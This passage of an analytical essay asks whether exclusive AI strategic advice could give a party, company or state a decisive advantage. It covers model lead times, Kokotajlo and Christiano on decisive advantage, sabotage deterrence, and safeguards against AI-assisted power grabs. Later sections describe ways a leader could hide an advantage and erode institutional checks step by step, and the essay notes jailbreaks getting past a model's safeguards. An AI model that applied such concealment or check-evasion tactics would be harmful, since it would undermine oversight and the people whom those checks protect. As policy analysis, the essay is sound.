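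The progress of odds engines is also a reason not to treat today's results as a limit. In a few years, they went from struggling against players rated 2000 to giving a knight to strong grandmasters, and much of the improvement came from training on human mistakes. The first AI strategists might similarly make poor use of what they know, then improve quickly once developers find a way to train them against realistic opponents.

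But greater skill can recover only what a party currently wastes. For A to match a party with twice its money and staff, the AI would have to double what A gets from each dollar and each hour of work, about six times the gain the consultants achieved in India. That might be possible for a party that spends half its budget on advertisements nobody watches, but one that already spends its money well would have to find the extra resources elsewhere.

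## How long the lead lasts and who shares the advice

In the original example, party B waits a year for an AI strategist as good as A's. That is a long lead compared with the gap in December 2026, when models that anyone can download are about three months behind the best ones on sale. How much a three-month lead would help A depends on how fast AI is improving and how long A's people need to turn advice into results.

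### Months and capability

The same number of months can be a small lead or a huge one. If capability doubles every *d* months, a group that is *L* months ahead has a system 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival's:

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
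| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A three-month lead would hardly be noticeable in the first row, but in the last it would be a factor of eight.

An eightfold lead in capability doesn't mean that *a*, the multiplier in the contest function, is eight. Capability has to be measured in some unit, and a factor of eight in one unit may make little difference in another. An AI that can handle eight-hour tasks on METR's scale is clearly better than one that can handle one-hour tasks, but nobody knows how many more elections it would help win. On the trend in the persuasion experiments, eight times as much training compute would add only about 1.4 points to a model's effect on opinion.

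Forecasting is similar. AI forecasters were improving by about 0.9 points a month in mid-2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a three-month lead amounts to about 2.7 points. On roughly the same scale, the best human teams score at least five points more than professional forecasters. As long as AI stays close to the professionals' level, B could make up for a three-month lead by hiring one of those teams.

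### What fits inside three months

Suppose A gets its AI on 1 January, B gets the same one on 1 April, and the election is in December. The two parties then have equal advice for about nine months of the campaign. In the earlier example, better advice gave A about an 85 percent chance of winning most of 25 contests. If the contests are spread evenly over the year, only about six of them happen while A alone has the AI, and A's chance of winning most of the 25 drops to about 60 percent.

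A slow start doesn't necessarily shorten the lead. Suppose A gets the AI three months before B, and A's staff need two months to learn how to use it. If B's staff also need two months, A will still be three months ahead in practice. The lead shrinks only if B learns faster, perhaps by hiring someone who has watched A's staff learn.

The timing of the lead also matters. If A gets its AI in September and B gets one in December, B doesn't catch up before the vote. An early lead is more useful for decisions that are hard to undo, such as recruiting the strongest candidates or signing a pact with the small party. Three months is plenty of time to do either, and B's adviser can't reverse them in April.

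### How far behind other models are

The easiest gap to measure is the one between the best models that companies sell and the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026) measured it on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score on a common index. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

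The gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the gap have passed since then.

Other measurements give similar or somewhat larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. The four-month gap equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

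In cybersecurity the gap is wider. The best open-weight model for cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that it scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

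The measured lead also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. This may be because developers can train a model for questions they have seen. They can't do that for next December's election, so the larger figure may be the better guide to strategy, but nobody has measured the gap in strategic skill itself.

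These figures apply only to a rival that has to rely on open-weight models, and most rivals don't. Party B can subscribe to Fable 5.2 as easily as A can. Good AI forecasts are also cheap. Scott Alexander asked AI forecasters from two competing companies whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One put the chance at 7 percent and the other at 8.8 percent, while a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. The first answer took five minutes and cost $8. When both parties can buy advice like this, neither has a lead in AI advice.

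One of them may still use it better. AI forecasting companies build a scaffold, a program that takes an ordinary model through a long research process step by step. Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, and several people in the field told Alexander that this was too low. Nine months is about three times the gap between Kimi and the best Claude model. If B built a good scaffold around a free model and A just typed questions into the best model for sale, B might well get better forecasts.

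### Models that most people can't use

To gain a large lead, A would need exclusive access to something better than the models on sale. AI companies have such access for a while with every new model, because they can use it before their customers do.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, with private models. This applies to both Anthropic and Moonshot, so the gap between them changes only if one kept its model private for longer than the other. If Anthropic used a model internally for five months before releasing it and Moonshot used its own for one month, the true gap would be four months longer than the gap between their release dates.

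A company can also release a model only to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to trusted organisations that defend important software. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The defenders had therefore had exclusive access to this capability for about five months.

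The defenders were still ahead in June, when Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had already made the question of who should have Mythos irrelevant. The defenders found 10,000 vulnerabilities in a few months. They could work that fast because many teams could search different programs at once, and each vulnerability counted as soon as somebody found it. Advice on a coalition or a war is harder to divide up.

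Restricted access also gives the people who have it no advantage over each other. If a company offered an AI strategist to 50 selected firms, each would gain on the firms outside the group, but not on the other 49. An exclusive strategist would probably be harder to detect than an exclusive hacking tool. Software companies notice when somebody reports thousands of flaws, whereas B's managers might see only that A's campaign had become unusually good, and attribute it to a new campaign manager.

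### Whether gradual progress can give a decisive lead

Many people expect a decisive strategic advantage only if AI improves in a sudden leap. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that gradual progress could be enough. He started from a prediction by Christiano that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast, and reasoned as follows:

1. In the industrial age, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Kokotajlo's example was the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910.
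2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of it takes between three years and about four months. A lead of that length should then be enough.
3. Technology companies quite often have leads that long.
4. A company could keep its lead for a few years by hoarding its own ideas while using everyone else's. Spying would not speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

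He concluded that, even with gradual progress, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

One reader objected to the first step because the German army of 1939 depended on fuel, steel and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo thought that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or adapted its economy within a year or two. The reader also pointed out that the United States invaded Afghanistan with something like a 30-year lead in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted this example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. It suggests, at least, that a group's advantage depends on its setting. A's adviser might likewise have a superb plan that relies on donors and broadcasters A doesn't control.

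Christiano objected that a company that hoards all its technology should fall behind one that sells its technology and spends the money on developing more. Kokotajlo replied that investors often fund a promising company for years before it makes a profit, and that a government could pay for a secret project out of taxes on everyone else's growth. Another reader suggested that a company could sell access to its technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

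AI companies already sell access to their models while keeping secret how they work. Secrecy protects their research, but it would not protect a strategic advantage, because a customer can use the advice without knowing how to build the adviser. If A's supplier sold the same adviser to B, A would lose its lead even if the method stayed secret. To keep the lead, A would need the supplier to turn away B and every other rival, and would probably have to pay for the lost income.

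### A mistake about time

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew the fourth step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He wrote that none of the readers who had criticized the step had noticed this mistake.

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a month, so the rival is ten months behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the rival gains 100 ideas a month, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only one month ahead. To stay ten months ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that the rival lacks.

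Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If both projects keep all their ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration, the distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

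The same correction applies to the table of leads. Shortening the doubling time from twelve months to one raises a three-month lead from a factor of 1.2 to a factor of 8, but only if the leader is still three months ahead after everyone has sped up. If most progress is public, the lead *L* shrinks roughly in proportion to the doubling time *d*, and the factor stays close to 1.2.

Kokotajlo still believes that a 30-year lead would once have been enough, and that a group needs a shorter lead as progress gets faster. He also thinks a single company could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of several years of rapid progress.

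Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. But Kokotajlo was imagining a company that took over the American government without a war, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", which is the kind of work an AI strategist would be good at.

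### AI that does AI research

If AI does more of the research on AI, and companies keep the results to themselves, less of the acceleration is shared across the field. Suppose capability normally doubles every twelve months, and the leader is three months ahead when it builds a system that makes its own research ten times as fast. When its rival builds an equally good system three months later, the leader has made 30 months' worth of ordinary progress, and its AI is 5.7 times as capable as the rival's, up from 1.2 times before the speed-up. The rival's research then speeds up too, and the rival stays three months behind.

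This is the most favourable case for the leader, because it assumes that research doesn't run out of good ideas or computing power, that nothing leaks, and that the rival can't buy the leader's system and use it for its own research. If the leader sells the system as soon as it is built, both companies' research speeds up at once, and the leader gains very little. A company that expects its AI to speed up research this much therefore has a reason to delay the release. The lead that outsiders can measure would then be much smaller than the real one.

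The extra capability also has to be in skills that matter for strategy. A company's AI could be 5.7 times as capable by METR's measure but only slightly better at advising on when to call an election.

### Chips

Computing power could also widen the lead. Mantell and Stewart report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, while the amount of new capacity doubles about every nine months. If China's total grew at that pace, it would need a little over two years to reach the present American total. Yet the best Chinese model is only about three months behind the best American one. Chips alone evidently don't determine the gap, perhaps because Chinese companies can learn from American models and rent chips abroad.

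The US government has made renting chips harder. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips completely.

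Longer intervals between releases would matter because an open-weight model falls another day behind each day. Suppose Moonshot is two months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its gap grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. If it releases one every twelve months, the gap grows to fourteen months and averages eight. Other Chinese companies may release something better in the meantime, so this example probably overstates the effect on China as a whole.

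Chip controls work only if a lack of chips is holding the rival back. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two possible worlds. In one, catching up is hard because it takes hardware, data and expertise that nobody can copy quickly, and a narrow lead in very advanced AI could be decisive. In the other, rivals catch up quickly by stealing a model, training a weaker model to imitate it, or finding the same methods themselves. Controls would then only delay them, and would be nearly useless if China could make enough of its own good chips. The small gap in late 2026 looks more like the second world, though the new rule has been in force for only two weeks.

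A rival with fewer chips is at a disadvantage even after it has an equally good model, because it can't run as many copies. However, extra copies add little to a single judgement. One reader of Kokotajlo's 2019 essay compared the situation to the age of battleships. A better design gave a country only a short advantage, because every country with enough shipyards soon built the new type. A country without shipyards couldn't have caught up even if it had the plans.

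### Copying the leader's strategy

Once B has an equally good adviser, it can do whatever A does. Mathematicians use a similar idea to show that the second player in games such as noughts and crosses has no strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then always win, which is impossible.

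Christiano extended this idea, called strategy-stealing, to competition between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He assumes that whatever such an AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with equally capable AI could do something similar and gain about as much for their resources. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Divide everything that matters in a contest, such as money, staff and computing power, into 100 equal shares. Suppose a brilliant strategist controls one of them.
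2. The owners of the other 99 shares have strategists just as good, so each share can follow the same strategy.
3. Since all the shares are in the same position, each can expect the same result. The results add up to 100 percent, so the average is 1 percent per share, however brilliant the strategy is.

A group with 60 percent of the shares can therefore expect to keep about 60 percent of the influence. If the assumption holds, the balance of power stays roughly the same when everyone has the advice.

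The second step is false while the leader has a better strategist than anyone else. Strategy-stealing therefore doesn't limit what A can gain before April or restore what B has lost by then. If A has used the first three months to increase its share of donors and volunteers from 50 to 55 percent, equal advice would tend to keep it at 55.

Secrecy is another reason copying can fail, even between equally good advisers. B doesn't need to see A's plan if its own AI can come up with the same one, but it does need to know about the plan to defend against it. If A is secretly negotiating with ten of B's members of parliament, B's adviser may not find out until they change sides.

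Some gains also go only to whoever moves first. The small party can join only one government, so B can't copy A's coalition deal once the small party has signed it. In war, a successful first strike may leave nobody able to copy it.

Some strategies also depend on resources that only one side has. Many companies might be able to build an AI that is excellent at nuclear strategy, but only a country with a large arsenal could act on its advice. Size can be a handicap too, because a group with 1 percent of the resources might hide until it is ready, which whoever holds the other 99 percent can't do.

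A group's goals affect how much advantage it gets, because some goals are harder to serve than others. Suppose A cares only about winning the election in December, while B also wants children to be better educated in 20 years. Developers can train an AI on election results and polls much more easily than on the distant effects of a school reform, so the same AI may be a better adviser to A. B also has to spend money on schools, while A can spend that money on advertisements.

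A group that cares more about avoiding disaster can lose to an equally strong rival that cares less. One reader of Christiano's argument gave an example in which country X gets one chance to seize control, and then country Y does. An attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise ruins both. If neither tries, each wins half the time. Either country values its own win at 3 points and ruin at 0. X values a win by Y at 2, but Y values a win by X at 0.

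When Y's turn comes, it will try, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from waiting. X can foresee this, so waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to X. Trying first is worth 1.8, and surrendering at once is worth 2. X therefore surrenders, although it has the same options as Y and moves first. Better advice wouldn't help X, because surrender is its best choice. The symmetry argument doesn't cover this game, because one side's gain isn't equal to the other's loss.

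Finally, B's chair has to accept the copied strategy. If A won with a plan that nobody at its headquarters understood, B's chair may reject the same plan when B's AI proposes it. But A's success gives B evidence that A didn't have, so B's chair will often find the plan easier to accept than A's chair did.

### From $35 to $2 million

Prediction markets already offer an example of a lead in judgement. Preseen's founder told Alexander that the company's AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one such market. That is almost a fivefold increase every month, and another seven months at the same rate would have turned the $2 million into more than $100 billion.

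Alexander asked whether the system could do it again, and the founder said no. The AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi. A bettor who finds a mispriced market can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. Other people had also started using similar AIs to compete for the remaining mispriced markets.

The first of these limits would have applied even if nobody else had built such a system, and Party A might run into it too. If its AI finds $5 million going to districts that A can't win, the party can move that money only once. Much of the gain from better advice may therefore come early in the lead. A short lead could then be worth more than its share of the campaign suggests, and a second year of exclusive access might add much less than the first.

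Competition ended Preseen's advantage, but Preseen kept what it had already won. In politics, the leader's early gains may be less safe. Once B has the same AI, it can fix its own wasteful spending, and A's improvement is then no longer an advantage. But A keeps whatever it has permanently taken from B, such as a candidate or a coalition partner, and any office it wins before B catches up.

Betting is also an unusually good field for an AI with a small edge, since the results come quickly and the bettor can reinvest the winnings at once. Even there, the fastest growth lasted only seven months and ended at $2 million, in an industry worth billions.

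## How rivals and institutions respond

Preseen's competitors could do little about its winnings except build similar systems. The rivals of a party or a government have more options. They can join forces against the leader, copy or steal its AI, refuse its offers, or threaten to use force. They have to notice the advantage first, so the leader has a reason to hide it, though hiding it usually means using less of it.

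### Acting on a secret without revealing it

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages that the German armed forces had enciphered on machines such as Enigma. An Allied commander might know exactly where an enemy convoy would be on a given day. But if the Allies had found every convoy, the Germans might have concluded that someone was reading their messages, and they might have replaced the cipher.

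The Allies therefore acted on this intelligence only when the enemy could explain the action in some other way. According to *Enigma · Volume 12*, an online history, before attacking a convoy in the Mediterranean they sent an aircraft or a submarine and made sure the convoy saw it. Special liaison officers at each field headquarters also controlled who could read the messages, so many people who could have used them never saw them.

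According to *Der Fall Wicher*, a history of Germany's suspicions about Enigma, German cryptanalysts found proof in late 1939 that the Poles had been reading Enigma messages for several years before the war. The Germans studied the machine's security again, improved other ciphers and told users not to send secret information or operational orders by Enigma. Allied access to Enigma was precarious for five and a half years, but it lasted. The Germans never lost confidence in Tunny, another cipher machine, although the Allies were reading its messages too.

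A navy that has broken an enemy's cipher can gain more by acting on only some of what it learns. Suppose its codebreakers can locate 100 convoys a year, and each unexplained attack carries a 10 percent risk that the enemy will change the cipher. If the navy attacks every convoy, it can expect about 10 attacks before it loses its source. Sending an aircraft first gives the enemy another explanation for the attack and cuts the risk to 1 percent, but the navy has only enough aircraft for half the convoys. It can then expect about 40 attacks in the year, four times as many, even though it leaves half the convoys alone.

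Using an advantage openly becomes the better choice near the end of a contest. If only five convoys will sail before the war is over, trying to attack every one openly gives about four attacks on average, while waiting for aircraft gives two or three. Party A should likewise use its adviser most freely just before the election, when B has no time left to respond.

Discovery would harm A less than it would have harmed the Allies, because Germany could have ended their advantage by changing its cipher, while B can't switch off A's AI. A can more easily lose the advantage it gets from a particular insight. If A's adviser notices that B's campaign manager always releases bad news on Fridays, A can exploit the habit only until the manager realises what A is doing.

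### Joining forces

Once rivals see the advantage, they can combine their resources. Suppose four countries have equal resources, and AI advice makes the leader's resources 20 percent more effective. With *m* at 5 in the contest function, the leader beats any one of the others 71 percent of the time. Its chance falls to 7 percent against two together and 1 percent against all three. Even if quarrels within the three-country coalition waste 40 percent of its resources, the leader wins only about 12 percent of the time.

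Coalitions are hard to form because each member would rather let the others bear the burden. They also need a way to put pressure on the leader. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, Miles Brundage lists measures that countries could take together against a state that breaks agreed AI safety standards. They could stop selling it chips, impose tariffs, restrict its financial transactions and, in extreme cases, threaten military action. Countries could use the same measures against a leader that had broken no rules but frightened them.

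The leader's best defence is to buy off a member of the coalition. Suppose country C expects 30 points if the coalition holds, and the leader offers it 40 to stay out. Nobody can force the leader to pay if it wins, so C should accept only if it thinks the leader is at least 75 percent likely to keep its word. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that states would trust such promises. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

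Being known for brilliant advice can make this distrust worse. Suppose A offers B ten deals. B would gain 2 points from each of six deals and lose 5 points from each of the other four, which are traps. If B can't tell them apart, it should refuse them all, because accepting them all would lose it 8 points overall. A then loses six deals that both sides would have wanted. Messages to the public can meet similar distrust. Weisiger expects people to resist an occupying power harder if they believe that anything in its favour is AI propaganda.

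A weaker AI can help here, because B only needs to check the deals. If B's own system can recognise most of the traps, B can accept some of the good offers, which also helps A. A might therefore gain by proposing simpler deals than its adviser could devise.

### Copying and stealing

Rivals can also try to catch up by getting the same AI. An essay in Lawfare predicts that AI will spread between countries faster than earlier weapons did, because digital technology is relatively easy to copy, and that being temporarily ahead will bring "only minimal rewards." Brundage cites RAND experts who think the leading AI companies are years away from reliably protecting their models against sophisticated state attackers.

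A rival that expects to steal the leader's AI has less reason to attack it, because that would destroy what the rival hopes to copy. In another of the RAND essays, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, spy on them, and then try to put the technology to better use.

### Whether better judgement could win a war

Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI presents five hard problems for national security. The first is the "wonder weapon", a sudden invention that gives whoever has it a decisive military advantage. Most of the RAND and Perry World House essays cover both such weapons and judgement, but several of their arguments also apply to advice.

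The political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI is likely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, in an operation that nobody can test beforehand. Even without AGI, the defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

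Chance also limits what an adviser can foresee. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent adviser on the other side can't know the choice until the order goes out.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. An AI strategist might be very good at estimating how high the other side will bid. But it can't make its own government care more about a distant island than its inhabitants do, and a government that cares less has good reason to be the first to stop bidding.

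This argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and only when their most important interests are at stake. Fearon accepts that early users of better technology may take territory that is less vital or defeat a non-nuclear neighbour, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. The persuasion experiments support his doubt so far, since AI shifted opinions only modestly and most of the effect faded.

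Weisiger notes that armies adapt quickly. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. He also expects a new military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find. Even a complete victory might not let the winner impose the government it wants, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Sarah Kreps thinks better judgement could make crises safer. If rival governments ran similar simulations of a blockade, they might agree on where it would lead and be less likely to misread each other. She thinks AGI itself is less dangerous than the long period before it, when nobody knows what rivals can do, so she prefers fast, visible progress. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments careless, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

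### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect any major power to sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, first through covert cyberattacks on the training of new models and, if necessary, through physical attacks on data centres. In their view, if every government knew this, none would dare to try for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the clearest reason for sabotage would be a huge number of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help.

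Critics doubt that governments could recognise the right moment to act against a rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a bid for dominance. American officials could also miss a real breakthrough if it came from a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Each country also has a reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

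False alarms could be common even with good spies. Suppose one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognise 90 percent of the real bids but wrongly raise the alarm over 10 percent of the other projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If rivals attacked after every alarm, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

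Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. In earlier work, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also argued that the threat of attack might not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart.

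Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make an AI race dangerous with or without their proposal. They think self-improving AI would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would give governments time to warn each other, agree on inspections and increase the pressure in steps. A rival determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research.

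Whoever is right, threatening to attack a rival's AI projects is a poor way to keep it from getting better strategic advice. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is answering customers' emails or advising a president on how to split an alliance. So a government would have to attack AI development in general, and few would start a war over a rival's improved diplomacy.

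### Surviving the lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Their RAND proposal from April, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, is meant to help the country avoid disaster and keep its options open whatever course AI takes. They drew on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

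Under Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and above all make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields well before others. He thinks strategic decision-making is among the fields where the benefit of more intelligence is hardest to predict.

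The proposals rest on different assumptions about how fast an advantage would appear and whether rivals would see it:

| | How fast | How visible |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Khoja | Months to years once AI does its own research | Visible enough to act on, and more so with inspections |
| AI Frontiers | Possibly in sudden spurts | Easy to miss or misread |
| Kreps | AGI 15 to 30 years away, as of 2025 | Visible enough for governments to track |
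| Brundage | AI better at nearly all computer work by the end of 2027 | Computing power is visible, its use much less so |
| Fearon | His argument hardly depends on it | Defenders can prepare without knowing the details |
| Mazarr | Gradual and uneven | The trend is visible, but no decisive moment stands out |
| Frelinger and Mueller | The strategy is meant for any speed | Resilience helps even if warning fails |

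Progress in 2026 has been much closer to Brundage's forecast than to Kreps's. If an advantage came quickly and stayed hidden, there would be little time for sabotage or negotiation. That makes resilience more attractive, because a country can build it beforehand.

The same idea applies to party B, which only has to still have money, candidates and allies at the end of the year in which A alone has the AI. B could keep a reserve that its chair can't spend before autumn, and sign long agreements with its most important partners in January. This fails if the election comes before B has caught up, because having a better adviser the following spring won't win back the lost seats.

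### Rivals at home and abroad

Fear of a foreign rival can weaken a government's own safeguards. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who believed the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

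Institutional procedures help protect a country from its own leaders. To dominate another state, a government has to overcome an army, and perhaps nuclear weapons, that it has never controlled. At home, a leader in office already commands the army and the police, and often appoints senior officials. The opposition has no army and relies on courts, elections and officials who refuse illegal orders, so a leader who wants to stay in power has to overcome only these checks.

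Suppose a leader must get past five independent checks and has a 50 percent chance at each. The chance of getting past all five is about 3 percent. If AI advice raises the chance at each check to 60 percent, the overall chance rises to about 8 percent. If two of the checks have already been removed, the overall chance is 12.5 percent without the AI and about 22 percent with it. In this example, losing two checks helps the leader more than the advice does, and it also increases the gain from the advice from about 5 percentage points to about 9. Real checks also depend on each other, since a legislature may be less willing to resist after the courts have given in.

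Forethought stresses that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove this limit by replacing them with systems loyal to one person. An AI that only gives advice can suggest whom to promote or what to promise them, but it leaves those people in their jobs, where they can still refuse.

### Safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought's proposals would make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. AI companies would set rules against helping with coups, have independent teams test whether their models follow these rules, and check models, training data and code for secret loyalties. They would also need security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a version without safeguards. Several independent organisations would have access to the most capable models. Governments would increase their oversight,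 ban partisan use of government AI, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

Rules about what AI may help with are harder to apply to advice than to weapons. A head of government has legitimate reasons to ask how emergency powers work, which judges will soon retire and what a small coalition partner wants. An AI could answer each question properly without detecting that the answers served a single plan. If audits worked, they would reveal a model's hidden loyalties, but they would not reveal that a user was hiding their purpose from the model.

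Giving several parties access addresses strategic advantage more directly. If the opposition, the courts and the legislature's staff can all consult an AI adviser as good as the leader's, the leader gains no advantage from AI advice but still has the power of office. They would need this access before a crisis began, and enough computing power and staff to use it.

Forethought accepts that there is a real risk of a powerful leader removing the safeguards, but argues that no leader can remove all of them alone. A company can build some limits into the system it supplies, and a legislature can keep its own oversight. Other safeguards become harder to abolish once people have seen them work and understand the reasons for them. A leader may also never consider seizing power without a clear opportunity. Forethought adds that powerful people who don't yet know who will end up in control have good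 reason to support limits on everyone.

This reply is strongest while power is still divided. If the leader's party controls the legislature and the government can put heavy pressure on the AI company, the legislature and the company may both be unwilling to enforce the limits. The leader then has to persuade fewer people, and may be able to replace those who refuse.

### A strategist that expects resistance

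A very good AI strategist would foresee all these responses and might advise the leader to look harmless, set opponents against each other and offer some of them a share of the gains. Cortés divided his opponents, and for years the Allies hid their knowledge from Germany.

A modest advantage is easy to hide. If A wins 15 of 25 contests, B can reasonably attribute that to luck, because A would do at least that well 21 percent of the time with no advantage. A would win 23 or more by luck only about once in 100,000 sets of 25 contests. The larger the advantage, the more A has to hold back to avoid suspicion, but A can choose where to do so. It might lose a few local elections on purpose and use its best plans on the two or three contests that matter most.

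A can also succeed by moving in small steps. Suppose B loses 4 points with each step and would lose 10 by fighting back. B never has a reason to resist a single step, but after five it has lost 20. B can avoid this without a better AI by deciding in advance to fight after the second step, whatever explanation A gives, provided A believes it will.

Offering a share works best when the leader can deliver it immediately. A leading party can give a smaller coalition partner its ministries on the coalition's first day, and courts can enforce some domestic agreements. A promise to share influence once the leader is dominant is worth much less. But delivering the share early gives the partner resources it could later use against the leader.

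Opponents with weaker AI do best when they only need to refuse. Suppose party A has the better AI and 60 of 100 seats in the legislature, but needs 67 votes to change the constitution. Party B's 40 members can block the change by voting no, even if they don't understand the plan A's AI came up with. A would have to win over seven of them, and B can watch for that by staying close to the members most likely to defect. But this protects B only while A needs the vote. If A can get most of what it wants by appointing new officials under the existing constitution, its AI will recommend that instead.
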